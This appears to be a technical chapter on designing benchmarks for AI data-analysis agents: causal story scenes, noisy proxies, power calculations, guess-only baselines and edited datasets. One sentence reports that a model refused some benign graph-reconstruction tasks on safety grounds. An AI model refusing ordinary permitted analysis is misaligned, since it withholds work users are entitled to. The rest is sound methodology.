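It is rarely possible to tell from a table alone which way the arrows point. In the hospital example, comparing patients of equal severity is correct because severity comes before the drug. If the drug changed how ill patients were, the same comparison would remove part of its effect. *CausalDS* (Leban and Sun, 2026) therefore gives the agent a written story along with the table. The story describes what influences what, and the agent has to work out the graph from it.

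Leban and Sun call each story, with its data and questions, a scene. To build one, their program starts with a motif, a small standard graph such as a chain (A affects B, which affects C) or a confounder with its two effects. It can enlarge the graph by grafting, which attaches another motif at a single shared variable. In the hospital example, grafting a chain onto the length of stay could add the cost of the stay and then the insurer's payment. Because the new motif shares only one variable with the old graph, a language model can name the new variables without changing the existing names.

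The program then assigns equations. Continuous variables may follow straight lines, saturating curves or small random neural networks, and yes/no variables may follow smooth probability curves, sharp thresholds or noisy logical rules. Leban and Sun can match the mix of equations and graphs to published ones.

Variable names can imply arrows that the graph lacks. If two unconnected variables were called "smoking" and "lung cancer", most readers would assume a link. A language model proposes the names, and a language-model auditor checks that every connected pair has a plausible direct effect and that no unconnected pair suggests one. In the first production batch, 146 of 895 scenes failed at this stage.

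Once the names pass, the language model writes the story, and another check compares it with the graph. A missing variable, a missing link or a reversed direction forces a rewrite. An added link triggers only a warning, although it could be just as harmful. If the hospital story hinted that specialists send patients home early, an agent could lose marks for reading the story correctly. Only five scenes in the first batch failed at the story stage, and 744 passed both checks.

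Leban and Sun also have evidence that does not depend on their own auditors. In 17 tasks, agents had to reconstruct the graph from the story alone. Twelve models attempted each task three times and recovered the graph exactly in 606 of 612 runs. Three of the six failures were refusals by one model on safety grounds. The tasks are a small sample from a pool of 953 scenes, but a misleading link in a story would probably have led several models to make the same mistake, and that did not happen.

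The graph also determines which questions can be answered. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which is unmeasured, affects both irrigation and erosion. Leban and Sun use existing software to test whether the effect of irrigation on erosion is identifiable from such a graph. Here it isn't, so the correct response is to abstain.

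Some economists would object to this answer because they would treat the subsidy as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a higher subsidy raises the share of irrigated fields by 20 percentage points and average erosion by 1 ton per hectare. Dividing 1 by 0.2 gives an effect of irrigation of 5 tons per hectare. This is the average effect if irrigation affects every field equally, but the graph does not guarantee that. The answer key is right under the graph's assumptions, and an agent that adds a common assumption of its own will disagree with it.

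### Noisy measurements

CausalDS can make a scene harder without changing the causal question. It removes some variables from the table and replaces each with several noisy measurements of it. The agent also gets a small calibration table, in which the true values appear next to the measurements. A continuous measurement has the form

*W* = *h*(*Z*) + noise

where *Z* is the removed variable and *h* is a function that the agent has to learn from the calibration table.

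The hospital example shows how such a table helps. Without the severity column, the drug's effect was not identifiable. Now suppose that the author also releases 40 rows with severity included, and that these show specialist visits for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. In the main table, 65% of patients on the drug saw the specialist. If *s* is the share of them who are severely ill, then

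0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.65

and *s* is 0.75, which is correct. Similar equations for the average stays give 10 and 2 days with the drug and 12 and 4 days without it, so the agent recovers the true effect of −2. The estimate is fragile, however. Only about 20 of the 40 calibration patients are severely ill, so the figure of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

Leban and Sun rely on this distinction. A hidden confounder, such as soil permeability in the irrigation scene, appears nowhere in the files, while a variable that they replace with measurements still appears in the calibration table. Each measurement depends on only one variable and affects nothing else, so the measurements cannot create or remove a confounder, and the added noise does not change which questions are identifiable. They release the same scene in several versions that differ only in how hard the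 variables are to reconstruct.

| Version | Variables replaced | Basic noise level | Rows with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None | Not needed |
| Proxy | 1–3 | 1–3 | 15% |
| Proxy, hard | 2–5 | 1.5–4 | 10% |
| Proxy, severe | 3–6, possibly including the outcome | 2.5–5 | 4% |

Leban and Sun choose the calibration table's rows to cover the full range of every replaced variable. This helps the agent learn what each measurement means, but it also reduces the correlations among the variables to between a quarter and a third of their true values. When the outcome is among the replaced variables, an agent that estimates an effect directly from the calibration rows will tend to underestimate it. The agent should use those rows only to interpret the measurements and then estimate the effect from the main table.

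Too much noise would make the task impossible in practice, so the program screens each set of measurements by its Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown value. For one measurement, this is roughly the squared slope of *h* divided by the variance of the noise. Where *h* is flat, different values of *Z* produce the same reading and the information is zero. The program adds up the information from all measurements of a variable and draws new measurements if the total is too low anywhere in the variable's range.

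### A simulated supply chain

An agent-based simulation has no single equation for the outcome. Its author writes rules for individual actors, such as shops and customers, and lets them interact over time. (These actors are called agents too, but they are simple programs and not language models.)

*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła et al., 2026) describes such a benchmark from the company deepsense.ai. In the simulation, producers supply a wholesaler, the wholesaler supplies shops, and the shops sell to customers. Some producers deliver low-quality batches of certain products. No column records quality, but the bad batches affect customer demand, shops' orders, the wholesaler's allocations and sales. The data-analysis agent has to trace goods back through these records and list the combinations of producer and product that had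 low-quality batches.

The task has four versions. The first has the raw records and a short prompt. The second adds redundant summary tables, the third has a less ambiguous prompt, and the fourth uses a different simulation with a weaker signal. Each answer gets a Jaccard score, which is the number of faulty combinations the agent correctly lists divided by the number of combinations on either the agent's list or the true list. If there are three faulty combinations and an agent lists two of them plus one that isn't faulty, it scores 2/4, or 0.5. Some models got perfect scores in several runs, so the records contain enough evidence to identify the faulty combinations.

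A simulation can include feedback that is awkward to represent in a causal graph. For example, sales influence what a shop orders, orders determine its stock, and stock limits its later sales. A graph without loops can represent this only by treating each day's sales, orders and stock as separate variables, so 100 days would need 300 variables for one product in one shop. In a simulation, the author writes the ordering rule once and the computer applies it on each simulated day.

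The drawback is that the author knows the rules but not all their consequences. Suppose an agent reports that a bad batch of yoghurt also reduced a shop's bread sales. This could well be true if disappointed customers stayed away. But no rule mentions yoghurt and bread together, and the list of faulty combinations doesn't show whether the claim is true. To check it, the author would have to rerun the simulation with a good batch and compare bread sales. One changed batch can alter many later decisions, so a reliable comparison might need many pairs of runs.

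### What each answer key can settle

All three kinds of generator can show whether an agent found the planted effect. They differ in how they handle other questions.

| Question | Hypothesis tree | Structural causal model | Agent-based simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a claim outside the answer key true? | Rerun the Python expressions | Intervene on the model | Run the simulation again |
| What would have happened to one row under a different treatment? | Recompute the row | Recompute the row with its original noise | Rerun the history with the same random draws |
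| Can the released columns answer the question? | Usually yes, since nothing is confounded | Test the graph | No general test |

A hypothesis tree is in effect a simple structural causal model, so its expressions could be used to determine whether many claims are true. *DiscoveryBench* instead has a language model compare the agent's answer with the stored hypothesis. *Searching for What Matters* tests each claim by intervention, so an agent can get credit for a true finding that nobody listed.

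The second question in the table is counterfactual, because it concerns something that did not happen to a particular patient, shop or customer. The hospital patient created earlier took the drug and stayed 10.7 days. The generator recorded that patient's noise, 0.7, so the author can calculate that the stay would have been 12.7 days without the drug. Nobody could observe both stays in a real hospital. CausalDS includes counterfactual questions, but they concern averages over many rows.

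A structural causal model therefore lets the author settle the most claims, provided that they concern its variables and are precise enough to test. If an agent reports that hospital stays are long because too few staff work at weekends, the author can't test the claim because the model has no staffing variable to change. If the agent reports that severity "matters more" than the drug, the author first has to decide whether that means severity has a larger effect or explains more of the variation.

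## Checking that a planted effect can be found

A structural causal model specifies the true process behind a dataset, but the agent sees only a finite number of rows. If a planted effect is too weak to detect in that many rows, a careful agent will report finding nothing, and a grader using the answer key will mark the report wrong. The agent can also be marked wrong if a stronger pattern hides the effect, or if the table supports a second answer that the dataset's author didn't record. An agent that skipped the analysis and guessed from the column names could still get credit.

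### How many rows an effect needs

The standardized difference, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the first example of the 1,000 shops, the discount added 3 sales and the noise had a standard deviation of 5, so *d* was 0.6.

An estimate is significant at the 5% level when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the estimate). To clear that line in 80% of tables, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. With *n* rows in each of two groups, the standard error of *d* is about √(2/*n*), which gives

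*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

An effect of 0.6 therefore needs about 44 rows per group, and an effect of 0.2 needs about 400. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* and get 393 for an effect of 0.2.

A planted effect must be larger to be found when the groups are unequal in size. For groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ rows, the standard error is √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). If 1,000 rows split into 500 and 500, an analyst has at least 80% power when *d* is 0.18 or more. If they split into 20 and 980, *d* has to be at least 0.63, because the 20 rows contribute nearly all the uncertainty. SleuthBench's injector therefore picks a category with enough rows when it plants an outlying category.

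The formula also treats rows as independent. Suppose hourly bike records come in groups of 20 from the same day, and the question is about holidays, which affect a whole day at once. If records from the same day have a correlation of 0.05, the rule that Naqvi and colleagues give for such groups multiplies the number of rows needed by 1.95. A table of 1,000 rows would then be equivalent to about 510 independent ones.

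An agent that searches many columns needs stronger evidence for each. At the 5% level, 66 comparisons would produce about three significant results by chance. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Level for each | Rows per group for *d* = 0.2 | Smallest detectable *d*, 20 rows against 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 390 | 0.63 |
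| 12 (every feature in a 12-feature table) | 0.0042 | 690 | 0.84 |
| 66 (every pair of those features) | 0.00076 | 890 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 1,200 | 1.11 |

The number of rows needed rises slowly with the number of comparisons, so a thousand comparisons need only about three times as many rows as one. The shape of an interaction can affect the number of rows far more. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, starts from the fact that the difference between two effects has twice the standard error of a single effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it needs (2 × 2)² = 16 times as many rows.

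*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* classifies interactions by whether the second variable reverses, removes or only weakens the effect. Take an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which by itself needs about 200 rows in total, and suppose that it changes in half of the table:

- If the effect reverses to −0.4, about 200 rows are enough to detect the interaction.
- If it disappears, the analyst needs about 800.
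- If it falls to 0.2, the analyst needs about 3,100.

SleuthBench's XOR effects are reversals, the easiest shape to detect once an agent has picked the right pair. An analyst would detect the weakening in the last case only about 35% of the time in SleuthBench's 1,000-row tables.

Power also depends on the analysis. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) measured it by planting effects of known size in the results of security tests on AI agents. For one model, a randomization test on twelve runs found a planted effect of 2 percentage points in 74.5% of trials. A McNemar test, which compares paired yes/no results, found it in 12.8%, partly because it used only two of the runs. A third, deliberately more conservative test missed every planted effect of up to 10 points. A dataset author who calculates power for the best possible test may therefore expect too much of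 an agent that chooses a different but reasonable one.

Estimating an effect's size accurately takes many more rows than detecting the effect. At 80% power, the standard error is 36% of the effect, so even an ideal estimate falls within 10% of the true size only 22% of the time. For estimates to be that close in 95% of tables with *d* = 0.2, each group would need about 19,000 rows.

*Searching for What Matters* accepts an estimated effect size only if it is within 10% of the true one, which is reasonable for its usual tables of a million rows or more. Its own agent, HypAgent, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.44 with 10,000 rows and 0.61 with 10 million. The 10% rule may explain part of that gap. If half of all customers leave and a planted effect makes the rate differ by six percentage points between two equal groups, a simple estimate of the difference from 10,000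 rows has a standard error of one point, so it meets the rule only 45% of the time. Most of the other methods did not improve with more rows, so something else was limiting their scores.

### How SleuthBench checks an inverted U

Jia and colleagues don't rely on a power formula. Their validator measures the edited table, because an edit can run without error and still be "overwhelmed by the base table". For an inverted U, it sorts the rows by the chosen feature, cuts them into five bins of equal size and checks three things:

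1. One bin has a higher average target than any other.
2. The planted centre lies inside that bin.
3. The averages clearly rise and then fall.

The bike example shows how a table can fail. The injector adds the same inverted U as before, centred on 20 °C, to two tables. The real trend is 4 rentals per degree in one table and 12 in the other. Suppose each temperature band below holds 200 of the 1,000 rows.

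| Temperature | Average rentals, trend of 4 | Average rentals, trend of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 °C | 85 | 117 |
| 8–14 °C | 202 | 290 |
| 14–19 °C | 259 | 391 |
| 19–26 °C | 285 | 465 |
| 26–35 °C | 264 | 508 |

The first table passes, but the second fails the last two checks because its hottest bin has the highest average and the averages never fall. The injector made the same edit to both tables, so its record alone would not have revealed the problem.

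The first two checks are weak on their own. Two averages of 200 rows rarely tie, and even with no effect, the planted centre would fall in the highest bin about one time in five. The third check therefore matters most, and its strictness depends on how large a rise and fall must be to count as clear.

Other templates have other criteria, such as a minimum number of rows in each group or a minimum signal strength. If the question needs a unique answer, the planted feature or pair must exceed the alternatives by a set margin. On the bike table, this rule guards against confusing air temperature with the "feels-like" temperature. The validator saves each measurement with its threshold and the decision, so anyone can see how narrowly a table passed.

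Some injectors retry when an edit fails the check. They try another feature or a fresh random draw, keep the first table that passes, and give up after a fixed number of failures. Jia and colleagues then validate the saved table again as a separate step. Retrying yields more usable tables, but it also gives bad tables more chances to pass by luck. If a check wrongly passes one bad table in five, five attempts that all produce bad tables would let one through 67% of the time.

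*Searching for What Matters* describes checks on the structure of its causal models but no test of whether each of the 351 effects shows up in the finished table. Strong effects can hide weak ones, so HypAgent subtracts the effects it has already found from the outcome before it searches again. Without that step, its recall fell from 0.51 to 0.39, so at least some of the hidden effects could be found with a better procedure.

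### Screening noisy measurements in CausalDS

CausalDS replaces some variables with noisy measurements, so an effect that is strong in the causal model may still be impossible to find if the measurements carry too little information about its variables. Leban, Saarinen and Sun screen out sets of measurements whose Fisher information (squared slope over noise variance) is too low.

The measurements' total information about the hidden variable must be at least 0.03 everywhere in the variable's range, and the average and the 10th and 25th percentiles of that total have their own thresholds. Suppose a measurement rises by 0.5 for each unit of the hidden variable and its noise has a standard deviation of 3. That measurement provides 0.5²/3² = 0.028, which is just too little. A second measurement of the same quality brings the total to 0.056, which is above the minimum.

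The minimum is lenient. With information of 0.03, the best unbiased estimate from a single row would typically be off by 1/√0.03, or about 5.8 units. That is close to no information for a variable with a standard deviation near 1. The check therefore mainly removes dead zones. For yes/no variables, the program instead adds up how well each measurement separates the two classes. The thresholds are stricter for measurements of the outcome. After a set number of failed draws, the program stops trying to generate that set.

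Leban and colleagues also estimate how well an agent could reconstruct each hidden variable. They fit three models and test them on held-out rows.

| Score | Measurements used | Rows with true values | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | The best single one | Calibration table only | Linear or logistic regression |
| Calibration fit | All | Calibration table only | Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) |
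| Upper bound | All | All training rows | Gradient boosting |

The upper bound is calculated using true values that no agent receives. For a continuous variable, the score is the share of its variance that the model explains. If the lower bound is 0.35 and the upper bound is 0.75, careful modelling can gain up to 0.40 over a naive fit. Leban and colleagues aim for scores between 0.3 and 0.8, and consider prediction too hard below that range and too easy above it. For yes/no variables, they use the probability that the model ranks a random "yes" above a random "no". Guessing scores 0.5 on that scale, so a lower limit of 0.3 would not exclude a model that only guesses.

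These checks don't guarantee that the causal effect itself is large enough to detect. That matters less for numerical answers, because CausalDS grades them by the size of the error, so an agent that reports 0 when the true effect is 0.05 loses very little credit.

### Which effect counts as the strongest

Even when a validator confirms that an effect is present, there can still be two defensible answers. Jia and colleagues point out that marginal association, predictive contribution and conditional effect can each rank the same variables differently. In the hospital example, the specialist visit ranks above the drug by marginal association, which is the raw difference in days of stay. The drug ranks higher by conditional effect because only the drug changes the length of stay among patients of equal severity.

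Predictive contribution is the accuracy that a model loses without a column. SleuthBench's noise template shuffles one column, and its business question is which numerical column one could drop with the least loss of useful information. On the bike table, an agent could reasonably drop the "feels-like" temperature, because the air temperature carries almost the same information. A validator that checked only each column's own correlation with rentals would miss this ambiguity, because "feels-like" temperature correlates strongly with rentals. The shuffled column is still the better answer in principle, but with 1,000 rows, dropping it could easily reduce measured accuracy more than dropping "feels-like" temperature.

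The same issue affects the traffic case, in which GPT-5.6 Luna compared measures such as mutual information and missed the planted pair (month and temperature). When Luna could also consult a fitted model of the interactions, that pair came out strongest and Luna chose it. The answer key was therefore right under one sensible definition of "strongest interaction", but the business question didn't specify one. An author can avoid the dispute by stating the measure in the question, although this tells the agent which analysis to run. Alternatively, the author can keep only tables in which every reasonable measure ranks the same pair first.

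Definitions of success can also penalise a valid route to the right answer. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for the root cause of a fault, requires the correct cause and at least half of the evidence on one reference path. Only 42 of the 64 tasks the paper analysed have a unique shortest route, and it acknowledges that other valid investigations may get too little credit.

### When only strong effects pass

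Strict validation protects careful agents, but it also removes the cases that make real analysis hard. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of research on health professions education in which the median study had 25 participants and fewer than 1% of studies had 80% power for a small effect. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* analyzed recordings of brain activity from psychiatric patients and controls and found average power of only about 10% with 30 participants. Of the features that reached significance in samples of that size, 98.6% appeared more than five times as strong as in the full dataset. A validator that required a clear signal would reject most such tables, so a high score on the tables it accepts is weak evidence of how an agent would handle the rejected ones.

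Selection also distorts the effects that remain. Suppose an author plants an effect with 50% power and keeps only the tables in which it is significant. The measured effect in those tables will be about 41% larger than the planted one on average, because the tables where it came out small were discarded. A grader that compares answers with the planted size would then mark down agents that measured the effect correctly.

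Authors can learn more by planting effects at several strengths and recording the power at each. CausalDS similarly releases scenes at several noise levels. On its harder exam, after adjusting for the model and the type of task, the average loss was 0.48 higher at the "hard" level than at the basic one, and 0.73 higher at the "severe" level, on a scale where a wrong yes/no answer has a loss of 1. On the more realistic exam, the average loss was only 0.03 higher at the basic level than on clean data. A benchmark with only clean data and the basic level would have missed most of the difficulty that noisy measurements cause.

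## Planting effects that contradict common knowledge

An agent may name a planted effect without measuring anything, even when the effect is strong, unambiguous and easy to measure. Suppose an injector adds an inverted U to the bike-rental table and the agent is asked which column has a "sweet spot". Most people would answer temperature without opening the file, and so would a language model.

Authors can measure the leak with a guess-only baseline, which is the score a model gets when it sees the question and column names but not the data.

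### Correcting a score for guessing

Let *s* be the agent's score and *g* the guess-only score. Suppose the agent works out a share *k* of the effects from the data and guesses the rest as successfully as the baseline does. Then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

If the guess-only model correctly guesses 40 of 100 planted effects and the agent identifies 70, the corrected score is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. This corresponds to the agent finding 50 effects by analysis and correctly guessing 20 of the other 50. An agent that matches the baseline scores 0, and a negative score means the agent would have done better by guessing.

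The formula is valid only if the effects an agent can find are no easier to guess than the others. Often they are easier, since familiar effects tend to be easy both to guess and to find. If the agent had found all 40 guessable effects by honest analysis, plus 30 more, the formula would still put the number it found by analysis at 50 instead of 70. Scoring the agent only on the effects that the guess-only model missed avoids this problem. Here the agent found 30 of those 60, which is also 0.5, but this score doesn't depend on how it found the other 40.

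### OpenHypBench without code

In *Searching for What Matters*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered a third of OpenHypBench's mechanisms without code. The other methods below used the same model, so this no-code score can serve as *g*.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0 |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and code) | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
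| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

By this measure, access to a table of at least a million rows improved Claude Code's precision but little else. ReAct with code recovered fewer mechanisms than the plain model without code.

The correction may be too harsh, because the model without code still saw some of the data. According to the paper's appendix, it received the column descriptions, a summary of each column's distribution, and 1,000 random rows. A model that saw only the column names might have scored lower.

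The rows probably didn't help much, though. With 1,000 rows, the six-point difference in leaving rates from the earlier example has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so even an exact calculation would meet the benchmark's 10% rule for effect sizes only about 15% of the time. A model reading the rows without a calculator would do worse. It must have guessed many of the effect sizes as well as the variables.

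This is less surprising given that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed both the mechanisms and their expected sizes, working from the same column descriptions as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models come from the same company, and models with similar training are likely to find similar things plausible. The model without code also beat every other method, including HypAgent, on simple threshold effects, the kind people tend to expect. The paper didn't test models from other companies, so it can't separate what any model would guess from what two Claude models have in common.

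### Five edited relationships in iNatDisco-800-CF

A stricter test is to edit a table to contradict what the model learned in training. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) does this with records from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post dated photographs of wildlife. The original dataset, iNatDisco-800, has 800 records of eight species and an answer key of nine patterns from published ecology. The paper's system, DiscoPER, found eight of the nine. But its language model's training data may well have included the fact that fungi fruit in autumn, so the score doesn't show that the system learned this from the table.

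They therefore built a second version, iNatDisco-800-CF, by editing the table and leaving the photographs alone.

| Known relationship | Edit | Pattern after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Birds move north in spring | Replace each bird's latitude with its species' average plus a little noise | No seasonal movement |
| Fungi fruit in autumn | Move 70% of fungus records to March–May | 77% of records fall in spring |
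| More species live near the equator | Delete 60% of records within 30° of the equator | Fewer species near the equator |
| Large mammals range widely | Redraw latitudes, with a narrow spread for mammals and a wide one for insects | Standard deviation of 2.5° for mammals and 14.8° for insects |
| Plants peak in spring and summer | Move 65% of plant records to November–February | Winter peak |

Zhao and colleagues describe all five as reversals, but the first edit only removes a pattern, leaving a correlation of 0.02 between a bird's latitude and the month. They also checked that the other patterns were present. The third is hard to interpret because the table has only eight species, and deleting records might not remove any of them.

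The edits also leave traces. The birds and mammals got new latitudes but apparently kept their longitudes, so some of their recorded locations could now be in the sea. Some photographs of dandelions now have winter dates.

In each round of DiscoPER, the language model proposes a hypothesis and the system tests it with code, first on a training part of the table and then once on a held-out part. The system accepts the hypothesis only if the effect size is at least 0.2 and the p-value at most 0.05 in both parts. The effect in the held-out part must also be at least 60% as large as in the training part. Every five rounds, a separate step reviews the accepted and rejected hypotheses and suggests where to look next.

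Zhao and colleagues counted a proposal as data-based if the model had used a tool to examine the dataset before making it, and attributed the rest mainly to the model's own knowledge. Over 50 rounds, the model kept proposing hypotheses from its own knowledge. Data-based proposals were the smaller share, though the review step increased their number. This measure is rough because the prompt already contains column statistics and sample rows, which the model could use without calling a tool.

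Most proposals failed the held-out test, including the claim that fungi peak in autumn. The claims that passed matched the edited patterns. Zhao and colleagues don't report recall for the edited table, so we don't know how many of the five patterns the system found. Their result concerns false claims, which the model kept proposing from textbook ecology and the testing code rejected. Without this filter, an agent might have included some of those claims in its report, but the study didn't test such an agent on the edited table.

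### Altered laws of physics

Textbook physics is even easier to recite than textbook ecology. The benchmark LLM-SRBench (2025) has 111 problems that disguise known laws and 128 with synthetic equations. One way to disguise a law is to solve it for another variable, so that *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² becomes *r* = √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*). In another benchmark paper, *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) object that a model can still recall the original law instead of working from the data. They accept that a model can't recall the synthetic equations, but point out that these don't describe anything in nature.

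Zheng and colleagues change the law itself. They write it as a tree of operations and numbers, then alter one or two parts of the tree, for example by replacing an exponent or turning a sum into a product. They adjust the units of a constant so that the units on both sides still match. One or two further changes give a medium version, and one or two more give a hard one. They made 108 altered laws from 12 originals. Each appears in three settings, either alone or inside a larger system whose other equations are given to the agent, which makes 324 tasks. Reciting the textbook law earns no credit for the formula, because none of the 108 altered laws matches it.

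The agent runs experiments by choosing inputs and receiving outputs, then submits a formula, whereas a data-analysis agent has to work with the table it gets. In 2025, GPT-5 found the right formula in 76% of tasks on average, ranging from 90% in the easiest group to 40% in the hardest. Researchers still use the benchmark with current models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) tested several Gemini models on all 324 tasks and had Gemini 4 Argon judge whether each formula was equivalent to the altered law.

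In a newer benchmark, agents can still get partial credit from memory. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes 118 problems from current research and changes the structure of a published formula for each. One change adds a term to a law relating the strength of ground shaking to distance from an earthquake. An agent scores 0.25 for finding the relevant variables or trends, 0.5 for the published formula, 0.75 for most of the new terms as well, and 1 for the complete law. GPT-6 averaged 0.72 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.59. Several other models were close to 0.5.

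Huang and colleagues also ran a guess-only test. They gave each model only a description of the input and output variables, asked five times for the published formula, and counted it as recalled if at least three attempts matched. All fourteen models recalled the formula in 11 problems, and none did in 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, at 44%.

These figures allow a rough correction for recall. If Claude Opus 5.5 had only recited the formulas it knew and named the relevant variables in the other cases, it would have scored 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.36. Its corrected score is then (0.59 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.36. Even this may be too high. Language-model agents proposed the new terms and a judge selected them partly for plausibility, so another model might guess some of them, as with OpenHypBench.

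*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) instead criticizes interactive physics benchmarks for typically keeping the standard laws, shifting some parameters and telling the agent which variables matter. Its simulated worlds have unfamiliar force laws, so the agent has to abandon its first idea of how objects move rather than just correct an exponent.

### Do models cling to what they know?

Surprising effects are a useful test only if models sometimes answer from prior knowledge instead of the data. Studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether they do.

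*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about the results of 40 published policy studies without giving them any data. One study found that fining parents who collected their children late from daycare made more parents late. The models got this right only 39% of the time. On questions with three possible answers, asking a model to think step by step raised accuracy by 27 percentage points when the finding was obvious, but by only 14 points when it was counter-intuitive. The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning starts from an intuitive guess and only partly overcomes it.

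The overall scores don't fit this explanation so well. On the same kind of question, the models were right 69% of the time about counter-intuitive findings and 68% about obvious ones. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive answers right. Planting a surprising effect therefore doesn't stop models from answering without the data if the effect has been published. For example, planting "fines increase lateness" to prevent guessing would reward models trained on the study.

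*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency. Five language models chose experiments in batches on seven datasets covering subjects such as proteins and catalysts, and received the results after each batch. Another language model estimated, from their reasoning, the probability that each of the five assigned to each option being part of the best candidate.

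A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If it expected its estimate to rise, it would already have raised it. Akke and colleagues found that the models' high estimates tended to fall and their low ones to rise, even after a correction for measurement noise. This indicates that the models overreacted, revising their estimates further with each batch than the evidence justified. The overreaction occurred whether or not the prompt contained the real chemical names, and estimates moved most after the first batch.

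He's models had only their own knowledge, while those of Akke and colleagues received new results in every round, none of which the researchers had altered to contradict established chemistry. A model could easily draw on its knowledge when it decides what to test and then give too much weight to the first results it sees. DiscoPER's behaviour on the edited wildlife records is at least consistent with this, though its testing code, not the model, determined what it accepted.

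Names can also affect a model's answers when they don't contradict common knowledge. Leban, Sun and Saarinen took ten CausalDS problems and wrote four versions of each, with different stories and variable names but the same numbers and correct answer. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B tried each of the 40 versions once. On a scale where the worst loss is 1, changing the story and names moved Kimi's loss by more than 0.05 on one problem and Qwen's on three.

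The stories hardly affected the arithmetic. On the numerical problems where Kimi's score was stable, its estimates agreed to at least ten digits across all four versions. The stories mostly affected whether the models treated the question as answerable from the data. On one problem, both models wrongly abstained for the same two stories, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. On another, Qwen correctly classified an effect as not identifiable in three versions, but changed its answer when the story was about rain gauges and satellites. That story resembled the setting for a known method that uses two measurements of a hidden confounder, and Qwen used that kind of argument although the graph did not support it.

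### Reversing, randomizing and renaming

Reversing every effect does not prevent guessing, because a model that always gives the opposite of the expected direction would then score 1. More generally, if the author reverses a share *q* of the effects, that model scores *q*, and a model that always gives the expected direction scores 1 − *q*.

| Share reversed | Always guess the expected direction | Always guess the opposite |
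|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

If the author reverses every expected effect, an agent that knows or suspects the rule can score 100% without opening the file. An ordinary guess-only baseline would miss this weakness, because it scores zero and makes the benchmark look safe. The author can instead toss a fair coin to decide whether to reverse each effect. No rule based on the variable names can then average more than 50%, even if the agent knows exactly how the author built the benchmark, because the coin tosses are independent of the names.

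The author has to toss a coin separately for each effect to decide whether to reverse it. If one toss decides a whole table, an agent can measure one effect and infer the direction of the rest. All five edits in iNatDisco-800-CF go against expectation, so an agent that found the spring fungi could have guessed that something was odd about the plants. Forcing an exact balance also leaks information, because an agent told that five of ten effects are reversed can infer the direction of the tenth after measuring nine.

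A similar problem affects *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), which has one scene with ordinary physics and 14 basic scenes that each change one law. The ordinary scene is a useful control, but an agent that always assumes a law has changed will be right in 14 of the 15 scenes.

Random directions also let the author measure how much an agent relies on expectation. Suppose an agent reads the direction correctly from the data for 60% of effects and otherwise states what it expects. It will score 100% on effects planted in the expected direction and 60% on reversed ones, or 80% overall. Correcting for the 50% it would score by guessing gives (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, the share of effects it read from the data.

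If a coin toss sets the direction of an effect, the agent can't use common knowledge to tell whether discounts raise or lower sales, but it can still guess that they affect sales. The author can also draw the column at random, so that a guess among 12 candidates is right one time in twelve. The drawback is that some tables will contain absurd effects, such as a shop's ID number driving its sales.

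| Design | What the agent can still guess | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Always reversed | The direction, once it suspects the rule | Every effect contradicts expectation |
| Random direction | Which variables matter | About half the effects contradict expectation |
| Anonymous names | Whatever the values or descriptions reveal | The agent loses knowledge it needs for causal questions |
| Invented domain | Whatever resembles a real domain | The author has to write a consistent world |

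Anonymous variable names remove expectations more directly. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses invented words such as "zory" and "qixy" for the variables in some of its causal questions. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much prior knowledge the agent receives.

But new names may not hide much. Akke and colleagues replaced the names of chemicals with generic labels while keeping the descriptions of their properties, and the models often performed about as well as before. In an ordinary table, a column of whole numbers from 1 to 12 is probably the month, whatever its heading. Anonymous names can also remove information the agent needs. In the hospital example, an agent has to know that severity comes before the drug to adjust for it correctly, and it can't learn that from columns called A and B.

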